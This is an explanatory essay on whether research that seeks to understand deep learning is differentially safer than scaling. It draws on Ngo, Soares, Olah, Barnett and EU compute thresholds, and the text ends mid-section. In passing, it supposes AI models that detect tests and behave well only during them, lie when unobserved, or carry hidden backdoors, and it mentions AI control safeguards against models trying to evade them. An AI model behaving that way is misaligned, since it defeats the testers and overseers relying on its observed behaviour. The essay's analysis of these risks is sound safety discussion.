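# Is research that seeks to understand machine learning safer than research that scales it up?

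## The two kinds of research, and what "differentially safer" means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Most of today's well-known AI systems, including chatbots, come from deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Some deep learning researchers try to explain why these networks learn as well as they do. Others make the networks bigger, train them on more data, and are satisfied if performance improves. People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about which kind of research the world should want more of, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some of the field's vocabulary.

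### What happens when a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Even modest networks have millions of them, and the largest have trillions. Training is the process of adjusting them. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set it out, anyone who trains a network has to specify an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective is normally a loss: one number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the data, so that lower is better. In its simplest form the learning rule for the parameters θ is

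θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a parameter stands at 2.0, its gradient is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, then its next value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. Training repeats this for every parameter, over and over. The learning rate itself is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that people choose before training begins.

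Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. In practice, more compute means running more chips for longer, which costs more.

A low loss does not show that a model is useful, so the field relies on benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a benchmark as a standard test with curated data, specific tasks and a fixed measure of success. Hardly anyone needs a model that sorts pictures into the exact categories of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, but researchers took a high score on it as evidence that a model could handle images in general. This inference sometimes fails because test questions leak into the training data or because a network learns a shortcut. For example, image classifiers recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach. Once a score becomes a target, developers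 can also raise it without improving what they cared about.

A researcher can record every parameter, gradient and loss value in a training run, which is more than a biologist can do with a cell. Yet nobody can tell from those numbers why the finished network generalises, meaning why it does well on data it wasn't trained on. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, because there are too many parts interacting in too many ways.

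### Understanding-oriented research and performance-driven scaling

Understanding-oriented research aims to explain or predict how learning systems behave, regardless of its effect on benchmark scores. Three bodies of work will come up repeatedly.

Approximate Bayesian inference estimates how probable each hypothesis is, given the data, when the exact calculation is infeasible. The exact calculation is Bayes' rule:

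P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible hypothesis h′. For a neural network, each setting of the parameters is a hypothesis, and there are too many to sum over. Suppose a hospital wants to know how far to trust a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Ordinary training yields one setting, which gives one answer per photograph. A Bayesian might instead fit a bell-shaped distribution around the trained setting, draw fifty settings from it, and classify the photograph with each. If forty-nine return "benign", the hospital has some reason for confidence in that answer, but if they split thirty to twenty, a doctor should look at the photograph.

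Learning theory is the mathematics of when and how well a system can learn from finite data. For example, in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht (2008) studied a shallow network that passes its inputs through a set of random functions and takes a weighted sum of the results. They identified conditions under which such a network classifies well, and proved a limit on its error on new data in terms of the size of the dataset and the number of random functions. Researchers can state this guarantee before running any experiments.

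Researchers in the science of deep learning look for regularities in how networks train and generalise, through experiments and proofs. Classical statistics suggests that a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its data and do worse on new cases. But larger neural networks tend to do better. Nguyen counts this among the field's sharpest departures from the older theory. In a typical experiment, researchers train a series of networks on the same data, each wider than the last, and plot the error on new data against size. In some settings the curve falls, climbs and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Theorists then try to derive the shape of the curve from simpler assumptions.

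Performance-driven scaling aims to raise benchmark scores or make products more useful, mainly by adding compute, data and engineering. For example, a company with a 10-billion-parameter language model might train a new one with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, which takes roughly a hundred times the compute. The team buys chips, keeps thousands of them running despite failures, filters the text and reuses settings that worked last time. The project succeeds if the new model writes better code, even if nobody on the team knows why.

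Improving a system once meant designing a better algorithm, which took understanding. Nguyen observes that scaling has reduced the need for explanation, because the gains from more data and compute have become fairly predictable, helped by scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute). Finding good explanations remains a separate and more uncertain task.

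The two kinds of research differ in their aims and methods. The distinction doesn't divide researchers into two groups, and it classifies papers poorly. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, an earlier paper by Rahimi and Recht, is both theory and performance work. Kernel machines, an older kind of model that compares data points through a similarity function, were slow to train on large datasets. The paper approximates the similarity function with a modest number of random features, so that fast linear methods can be used instead. Its stated purpose was to speed up training, and it reports beating the best large-scale kernel machines of the day, but it also proves bounds on how good the approximation is.

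Simon and colleagues are just as open about wanting a theory of deep learning for scientific reasons, for practical ones (better performance from a fixed budget of compute and data, less tuning) and for safety, since it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A successful theory would serve all three purposes, so someone who wanted only the safety benefits would have no obvious way to get them without the others.

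### The alchemy exchange

The most public statement of this contrast came in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main annual conference. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, was accepting a test-of-time award for the random-features paper just described. In his speech, he complained that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), a craft whose practitioners had methods that worked but little idea why.

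Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, found this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is another goal and that, historically, the invention usually comes before the theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists tend to study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He also thought that Rahimi's attitude had done damage before. For over ten years, he said, the field neglected neural networks, although they worked, because they weren't guaranteed to converge, and researchers worked instead on inferior methods they could prove things about.

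The history is less one-sided than LeCun made it. Nguyen gives spaceflight and semiconductors as technologies that grew out of theory strong enough to support prediction. Simon and colleagues use the aeroplane, one of LeCun's own examples, but add that aerodynamic theory, once it existed, led to better aircraft. So theory can improve a technology even if it arrives late, which matters to anyone who hopes that theory will be harmless.

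Rahimi narrowed the gap further in *Response to Yann LeCun*, where he conceded that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up, and that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, small building blocks that people could teach to one another, so that newcomers could approach LeCun's level of productivity. He was asking for rigour as a way of getting more done. If he was right about its effects, more understanding of this kind would have sped up the whole field, capabilities included, and neither man discussed in his letter whether that would be good.

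Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

### Differential technological development

Rahimi and LeCun did not address whether it matters which kind of progress comes first, but that question has its own literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build a technology if it is feasible and there is a lot of money in it, and for some technologies a single breach of the ban would be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies",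 above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology this means developing vaccines and diagnostics early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when responsible countries made them.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into something closer to a policy tool. Their model case is climate change, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones, so it matters when they arrive. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that lower it: safety technologies, which modify the risky technology; defensive technologies, which protect against it without changing it; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits with less danger. The approach works only if someone can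 foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

Foreseeing the effects is the harder part for research on learning. A method for detecting faults inside a trained model looks like a safety technology. A theory of training might help to find such faults but might also make the next model cheaper to build, which would put it in two categories with opposite recommendations. The same problem arises outside AI. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It appeared to be defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen found that well-informed people would say the answer in a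 case like this was obvious, then disagree about what it was.

Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in his list of technologies worth having early. He argued that its dangers have to be faced at some point anyway, and that it would help with other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, although he thinks it plausible that using it for defence may prove essential. He suggests that whether people classify a technology as risk-reducing may depend partly on which danger they happen to be discussing.

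### A simple model

Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, as distinct from what it is disposed to do. Control is people's ability to predict, steer and correct what it does. Suppose dangerous capabilities will arrive T months from now, and the safety work needed to control such systems will be finished N months from now. The safety margin is T − N, which is positive if the work is finished before the capabilities arrive.

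Now a research project produces a result. The result saves s months of the needed safety work, and it brings the dangerous capabilities c months nearer. The new margin is

(T − c) − (N − s) = (T − N) + (s − c)

so the margin changes by s − c. Bostrom's neutral development is the case where s equals c. Both quantities are differences from what would have happened otherwise: if another laboratory would have found the same efficiency trick two months later, the trick brings dangerous capabilities nearer by two months at most, however clever it is.

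Suppose project A is a method for finding faults in trained models, project B is a scaling run, and project C is a deep theory of training. All the numbers are invented.

| Project | s (months of safety work saved) | c (months nearer to danger) | Ratio s ÷ c | Change in margin s − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | −2 |

Project A is good by any measure, so the interesting comparison is between B and C. For each month by which it hastens dangerous capabilities, the theory of training advances safety by 0.75 months, compared with 0.25 for the scaling run. It is differentially safer, meaning that it adds more to safety, relative to what it adds to capabilities, than the scaling run does. But it still leaves the world with two months less margin than if nobody had done it, and half a month less than the scaling run would have.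 An argument that a project is safer than scaling can therefore be sound even when the project is not safe to do.

Whether to use the difference column or the ratio column depends on what the project replaces. If C comes on top of everything else, the difference is what counts, and C does harm. But suppose the industry is going to advance by eight months' worth of capabilities in any case, and the only open question is how. Four projects like B would get it there but reduce the margin by six months (four times 1.5), while one project like C would reduce it by two. In that case C is the better choice, and the ratio is the right guide. Much of the dispute over theory and scale depends on whether a project displaces other work, often without anyone saying so.

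The model is crude. It treats safety work as a single queue that a result can shorten, and it assumes that someone can estimate s and c in advance, which is optimistic for basic research. If a theorist guesses that s is between 2 and 12 and c is between 1 and 10, the difference could be positive or negative. Still, the model shows what the parties disagree about.

Some people think understanding is safer because we can control only what we can predict. In their view, research into how learning works has a high s and a modest c, while scaling has a low s and a high c. Others think theoretical insight is more dangerous because its c is far larger than it looks. An idea that makes training cheaper keeps helping everyone who learns of it, whereas each scaling run has to be paid for again. A third group, including some of the experts consulted by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the line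 is in the wrong place. They believe s and c vary so much between projects, within both theory and scaling, that the label is a poor guide to either.

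## The case that understanding is the safer thing to pursue

Developers can usually find out whether a new model is more capable by testing it. They can't always find out in the same way whether it is safe. People who favour understanding-oriented research start from that difference, and in its strongest form their argument has four premises:

1. Developers can improve capabilities by trial and error, because success is easy to measure and a failed attempt costs them little except time and compute.
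2. Developers cannot make AI safe by trial and error alone, because some failures are rare, hidden or irreversible.
3. Where people cannot learn from failures they have to predict them, and predicting what a system will do in new situations requires an understanding of how it works.
4. Where trial and error already works, understanding adds comparatively little, because developers would have found most of the same improvements anyway.

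The first three premises imply that safety depends on understanding more than capabilities do. That alone doesn't make understanding-oriented research safer than scaling, because something essential to safety can also greatly improve capabilities. The argument therefore also needs premise 4, that this research improves capabilities only a little.

### What tests can show

Suppose a team has a benchmark of 10,000 questions, and a change to the training recipe raises the model's score from 70% to 72%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.6 percentage points, so the team can be fairly sure the change helped. They can keep it without knowing why it worked. If the score had fallen, they would have dropped it and lost a few days.

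Suppose the same model does something catastrophic once in every million uses. The probability that it passes 10,000 tests without a failure is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, the team would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. Even at that rate, if a hundred million people used the model once a day, it would do something catastrophic about a hundred times a day.

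More tests help find rare failures, at least if the tests resemble real use, but not hidden ones. A model that detects tests and behaves well only during them will pass three million as easily as ten thousand. A team may see an irreversible failure clearly and still have no chance to use what it has learned.

Many safety problems can be fixed by trial and error. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* discusses a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model's behaviour felt off. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools (tools for studying the internal mechanisms of trained networks), thinks that such tools might have let the testers trace this vague impression to a cause in time. They might have, though the company has an interest in the conclusion. But the flattery was common enough for people to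 notice, and OpenAI could withdraw the model. Premise 2 requires only that trial and error can't fix some failures, and the argument is about those.

Few people would claim that researchers already understand machine learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and thinks that interpretability lags behind AI as a whole. "Unprecedented" may be too strong, given LeCun's example of the steam engine. Still, the builder of a steam engine knew what each part was for, while nobody knows this about the parameters of a large network.

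### Ngo's two properties

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo starts from a question about terminology and arrives at the value of understanding. Alignment is roughly the match between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" work well as descriptions of AI systems but badly as labels for research.

One reason is that nobody can foresee what research will lead to. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on earth. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. It made language models more obedient, but also better at completing tasks. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI work that unaided people can't check, may help catch misbehaviour and will probably also yield better training data. Ngo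 mentions a case where AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is very hard, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended work on human feedback and on language-model agents. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research but "applications research", because it improves performance in a narrow domain and won't generalise far. This matters for any comparison with scaling, because someone who works on theory might otherwise have tuned a shop's recommendation system, which wouldn't have brought dangerous AI nearer.

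Since he can't sort projects by their effects, Ngo looks for general traits that make research valuable for preventing misalignment. He settles on two.

The first is a focus on the worst case. Most machine-learning research tries to improve how models behave on average, whereas people who worry about alignment want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and occur mainly when a model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this to computer security, which in practice takes different skills from ordinary software engineering and seldom happens unless it is some team's main priority. He expects the same of AI because, even if principled capabilities research could in theory solve alignment problems, developers face a lot of pressure to trade some worst-case safety for better average performance. Existing methods for finding the worst case are also limited. Red-teaming, in which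 people or programs attack a model to expose its faults, finds only the faults that the attackers are skilled enough to provoke. Mathematical proof that a model is safe would be better, but Ngo thinks it would take significant breakthroughs even to state the properties worth proving.

The second trait is a scientific approach, which for Ngo means trying to understand how things work, as opposed to engineering, which tries to make them work. He expects the big breakthroughs in alignment to be relatively simple and easy to recognise, like new theories in physics, rather than a huge program that somebody has to check line by line. This makes him hopeful that AI systems could do some of the research and that people could verify the results.

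Ngo then narrows this criterion considerably. He expects most scientific work on optimisers (learning rules) to produce better optimisers but little understanding of the trained models. He values science that studies cognition rather than behaviour, a distinction he takes from psychology. The behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century held that nobody could study internal mental states scientifically. B. F. Skinner described language as a set of responses to stimuli, and Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't explain how people handle sentences they have never met. Ngo thinks most machine-learning researchers work as Skinner did, studying how training data determines behaviour and saying little about what goes on inside the model.

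Testing a model's behavior may be enough for narrow tasks. But two models could answer every test question honestly, one because it has learned to value honesty and the other because it has learned that people check its answers. Their records would be identical, so only someone who could look inside them could predict which would lie when unobserved.

Ngo combines the two traits in a table, with an intermediate column for research on moderately bad cases.

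| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. The field of AI control develops safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them. Concept-based interpretability looks for human concepts inside a network, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computation itself. Agent foundations is the mathematics of goals and decisions in idealised agents. Ngo proposes to call research near the bottom right "alignment research" and research near the top left "capabilities research",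 with a spectrum between them. He admits that where he places each field is subjective and expects the placements to change.

The table places scaling in the capabilities corner, so it broadly supports pursuing understanding. But optimisation science is only one step away from scaling, and it includes much of the science of deep learning. Ngo's argument therefore strongly supports some research aimed at understanding, but barely supports other research of that kind. AI control raises a separate problem, for premise 3. It deals with the worst case, yet Ngo classes it as a science of behaviour. If guards and limits can contain a model whose workings nobody understands, then prediction from understanding is not the only alternative to learning from failures. A defender of premise 3 must add that such safeguards won't hold against systems much more capable than today's, which is plausible but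 not obvious.

### Which shortcuts are good enough

A later review of Ngo's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, agrees with his general direction but changes his axes and adds two more.

The reviewer replaces the distinction between cognition and behaviour with one between "gears-level" research, which explains the mechanism behind a phenomenon, and surface-level research, which only records the phenomenon. A researcher can look inside an algorithm and still do surface-level research, for instance by finding that performance goes up when a certain parameter changes.

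The reviewer distinguishes robust methods from fragile ones, rather than worst case from average case. A fragile method is good enough when failures are tolerable, because people can fix the system each time it goes wrong until they are satisfied. They need a robust method when even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer prefers this distinction because it is often unclear which situations an "average" covers, and because a rare failure may have a systematic cause rather than being bad luck.

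The first additional axis separates research on both AI and people from research on AI alone. Alignment is a relation between the two, and people are confused about their own preferences, so the reviewer wants a theory of agents that applies to both. The second axis separates precise statements, preferably mathematical ones, from vague ones. Precision isn't enough, because a scaling law can give a model's error to several decimal places without explaining why the error falls.

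The reviewer concedes that principled research often helps capabilities as well as alignment, but considers less principled research clearly worse because it is often sufficient to advance capabilities and unlikely to be sufficient to solve alignment. For example, adjusting a chatbot's training until its scores go up makes it more capable, whatever the reason for the improvement, but a chatbot adjusted until it stops misbehaving in tests may still misbehave elsewhere.

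This is the asymmetry of premises 1 and 2, and it is persuasive up to a point. However, calling a method "sufficient" only means that people can reach a result with it, however long that takes. A developer who could eventually reach some level of capability by trial and error might reach it years earlier with a good theory. The reviewer seems aware of this, since the review also recommends that researchers begin with the parts of a theory of agents that don't immediately allow anyone to build one, just as someone assembling a dangerous machine should put in the dangerous parts last. But the reviewer doubts that there is still time to be so careful.

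The reviewer also doubts that deep learning is the right thing to understand. It might be better to find another path to AI that rests on understanding from the start. So a person can accept the asymmetry argument and still give the science of deep learning a low priority.

### Designing systems on purpose

Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, hoped that understanding would change how people build AI. Hubinger (2019) reports this in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his own interpretation. Olah contrasted the usual practice of trying techniques on benchmarks until something works with "deliberate design", in which researchers use interpretability tools to learn why a model works and improve it on that basis. They would then know more about how it could fail. He also expected people's standards to change. People who have only seen bridges built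 by piling up wood may not know what to worry about when someone starts a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when nobody has done so. Olah agreed that this would probably speed up capabilities. He thought that faster progress and a safer way of working would come together, since both depend on deliberate design beating automated search for better models. Even if it doesn't, the tools could still help people check finished models. He was willing to bet that the benefit would be larger than the harm.

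Simon and colleagues have a similar ambition for the theory of training. They think a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical account of how a network's parameters move during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, and simple laws that describe large networks in aggregate. They also cite progress in understanding hyperparameters separately from the rest of training, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

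Besides arguing that regulators need a clear description of what they regulate, they claim that a theory could help with safety in two ways. It could identify the variables and mechanisms that matter in large models, which would help with reliability, oversight and control. It could also support mechanistic interpretability. They compare interpretability to biology because it catalogues the parts of a trained network, and learning mechanics to physics because it would explain from first principles how training produces those parts. They also want the theory to be explicit about where it breaks down. That would be valuable for safety because engineers would know when to stop relying on its predictions.

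The same paper promises better performance at fixed compute. It can already cite results of this kind, including scaling laws that help developers divide their compute between model size and data, hyperparameter transfer (tuning settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one), and new optimisers that came out of theory. The safety benefits it describes are mostly ones that a theory "could" provide. This may only be because the field is young, but Ngo predicted this pattern for work on optimisers.

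Ngo's other criterion raises a further doubt. Simon and colleagues observe that the work they describe favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, and that it mainly seeks to describe coarse aggregates. A theory could correctly predict a 1% error rate without distinguishing harmless slips from one disastrous kind of mistake. Older learning theory does prove worst-case bounds, though these don't fully address Ngo's concern, which is the single worst thing a model might do. The bounds typically hold for the worst possible source of data, but they limit only the average error on that data.

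So the safety case for learning mechanics depends heavily on its indirect contribution through interpretability. A theory of training serves the purpose Ngo cares about if it helps researchers find out what a particular model has learned.

### Soares's request and the entanglement reply

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked people who push the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake to stop. He believes that everyone will die if somebody builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, before people understand what they are doing. He thinks it is imperative to build such AI eventually, and he wasn't asking for a permanent halt.

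In the meantime, Soares suggested, these researchers could do something equally enjoyable, such as trying to figure out why modern AI systems work as well as they do. He required, or at least strongly preferred, that they do this within a network of people from several organisations who commit not to use their insights to push the frontier until they understand what they are doing. He evidently didn't fully accept premise 4, since this commitment would be unnecessary if understanding added little to capabilities.

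In the comments, Soares clarified that he was not asking people to avoid every action that might advance capabilities. He thinks plenty of alignment research is potentially entangled with capabilities research, and his request was not aimed at people who do alignment work and regret its side effects. One commenter replied that nearly anyone who read the post would put themselves in that group. Another agreed that the exemption gives people a handy excuse, but thought the request would still have some effect.

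A different commenter made the more fundamental objection that the two tracks cannot be separated, because good interpretability tools are also good debugging tools. Programmers who work on computer graphics have detailed tools for seeing what happens at each stage of a calculation, and the commenter found it absurd that people build complex deep learning systems without anything comparable. If the loss stopped falling during a training run, a team with such tools might see that one layer of the network had stopped passing on any signal and repair it the same afternoon, whereas a team without them might try twenty changes before one worked. The same tool might also reveal that a finished model can tell when people are testing it. The commenter thought neuroscience could also serve both purposes, since an account of empathy could help with alignment while other findings speed up deep learning.

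Somebody then asked for an example of a substantial advance in performance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and claimed that this research had so far had almost no side effects on capabilities. The same person proposed a test in which researchers apply a safety technique and see which changes, a general measure of capabilities or a measure of safety, such as how well people can detect a hidden backdoor in a model.

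The test is useful, but it covers only what a technique does to the model being studied, not what happens when someone else reads the paper and designs a better network. Another commenter gave the example of Hyena Hierarchy, a network design that might let language models handle much longer texts. The paper introducing it cited interpretability research on induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The commenter cautioned that the design still had to live up to its promise.

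*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published at Stanford, goes further and claims that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. It credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements in two other designs, H3 and BASED, and mentions gains in image models from another interpretability finding. The essay is a defence of interpretability, so it may credit the field too generously. It also counts informal analysis based on intuition and rough experiments. Almost every competent engineer does some of that, so this definition makes even trial and error partly a form of understanding.

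The entanglement reply doesn't undermine premises 2 and 3. Somebody still has to predict rare and hidden failures, however useful a debugging tool is to product teams. The reply does weaken premise 4, the claim that understanding adds little where trial and error already works. Saving nineteen experiments is a real gain in capabilities, even though the team would eventually have reached the same result. The Stanford essay's broader claim that every major innovation depends on analysis would also weaken premise 1, because it would mean capabilities never advanced by trial and error alone. But much of the support for that claim comes from the generous definition.

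How much this weakens the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has. Take again the invented theory of training that saves six months of safety work, and the scaling run that saves a quarter of a month for each month by which it brings dangerous capabilities nearer. The theory reduces the safety margin if it brings those capabilities nearer by more than six months, but it remains differentially safer than the scaling run until that figure reaches 24 months, since 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. Between six and 24 months, the theory does harm if it is added to everything else but is a good replacement for scaling. People who defend understanding can therefore admit a great deal of entanglement, provided that the researchers they recruit would otherwise have been scaling.

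Soares's network is a way to reduce how much insights contribute to capabilities. An insight shared only among people who have promised not to apply it doesn't advance capabilities until somebody breaks the promise or an outsider makes the same discovery. But safety researchers outside the network can't use the insight either.

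## The case that theoretical insight is more dangerous than scale

People who are wary of theoretical insight mostly accept that safety depends on understanding, but they reject the claim that understanding adds little to capabilities. In their view, a good theory of training could do more to hasten dangerous AI than any single scaling run. A better method makes every existing chip more useful, is easy to copy, and can't be taken back once people know it. Scaling requires expensive chips that fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, so a government that wanted to slow it down would at least have something physical to monitor.

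### One idea and every chip

The argument starts from a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from each arithmetic operation, compared with a baseline method. A method with an efficiency of 2 needs only 10^24 operations to match the performance the baseline reaches with 2 × 10^24.

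Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations to train a model. If the largest doubles its stock of chips, its effective compute doubles and the other two gain nothing. If somebody instead publishes a training method that is ten times as efficient, effective compute rises tenfold for all three at once. The smallest can now train a model that only the two larger developers could train before, and the largest can train a model that nobody could. Every chip that any of them buys later also provides ten times as much effective compute.

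Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f depends on the algorithms. Buying chips raises b for one developer. A better algorithm raises f at every b, so it helps everyone who has it, whatever their budget. Pilz and colleagues call the smallest developer's gain the access effect and the largest developer's gain the performance effect. They conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, though cheaper hardware explains part of the drop.

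The formula somewhat overstates the power of insights because it assumes that a method helps small and large runs equally and that anyone can adopt it without effort. Pilz and colleagues themselves point out that training with very large amounts of compute is a difficult engineering problem, so having the chips and the method doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

### Rules that count operations

Some governments already regulate AI by compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the law then classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and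 fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth after ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years. This takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year and about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. The table shows the case of a capability that takes exactly 10^25 operations today, assuming a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and a three-month training run.

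| Gain in efficiency | Operations needed | Chips needed | Years at 3-fold growth | Years at 6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | about 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | about 320 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100-fold | 10^23 | about 32 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 10^22 | about 3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The developer needs a data centre in the first row but only a desktop computer in the last. A regulator who keeps the threshold at 10^25 will miss the later models, but lowering it to keep up means monitoring more and more small clusters, and eventually private computers. A single insight that cut the compute needed by a factor of ten would move developers from the first row to the second as soon as they adopted it.

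These rules already allow for some of this. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also expect regulators to adjust such limits, usually downwards as efficiency improves but perhaps upwards if society learns to cope with the models. Providers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines also address one way of getting round a compute count. When a developer makes a small model out of a large one, the large model's compute counts too in deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model. But if a developer trains a small model from scratch with a better method, there is no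 large model's compute to add.

Compute was never a perfect measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a compute threshold, such as letting a finished model work longer on each question, or fine-tuning it (training it a little further), which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. It also quotes Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If she is right, an insight that undermines these thresholds does less damage than it seems to, because they were likely to fail anyway.

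A more serious objection to blaming theory in particular is that doubling efficiency weakens the threshold by the same amount whether a team does it by trying forty small changes or a theorist does it with one proof. If tinkering accounts for most of the growth in efficiency, stopping the theorists would give regulators little extra time. Theory would be especially dangerous only if it caused sudden jumps. At threefold annual growth, a regulator has about two years to respond to a tenfold change, but would have no time if an unexpected discovery produced that change at once.

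### What governments could not undo

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they ever decide to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Soares does. He examines an international plan under which states would forbid training above a compute limit, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and check on each other. He thinks this is currently feasible because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

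Barnett then rates how hard each of the plan's possible failures would be to reverse. He calls the spread of untracked hardware "difficult", and both continued algorithmic progress and radically more efficient new approaches to AI "almost impossible". With enough political will, inspectors can find a hidden data centre and switch it off, but they can't make people forget a training method. He cites estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, a compute threshold would have to be lowered tenfold in under seven months to keep covering the same capabilities.

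Barnett therefore thinks that governments would need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Ideally they would restrict only work that raises general capabilities. They might regularly interview leading researchers about their work, which he considers easier because relatively few people can advance the frontier. He leaves open exactly which research to restrict. It would be very hard to decide, for example, whether to restrict a mathematical account of training that explained why networks generalise and also halved the cost of training them.

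However, Barnett gives the same "almost impossible" rating to the development of catastrophically dangerous models, which scaling could produce. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a cluster of only a few. The parameters of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A scaling run can therefore also produce something that spreads easily and can't be recalled.

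That removes much of the contrast between insight and scale, but not all of it. A company can guard a file more easily than an idea, since its researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Someone who learns a better training method can also use it for every model they train afterwards, whereas a thief who steals a model gets only that model.

### Soares's warning about interpretability

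In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) wrote that he had long supported interpretability research and still did, but he didn't think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. If they came to understand AI systems in ways that could significantly advance capabilities, he wanted them to keep those findings to themselves.

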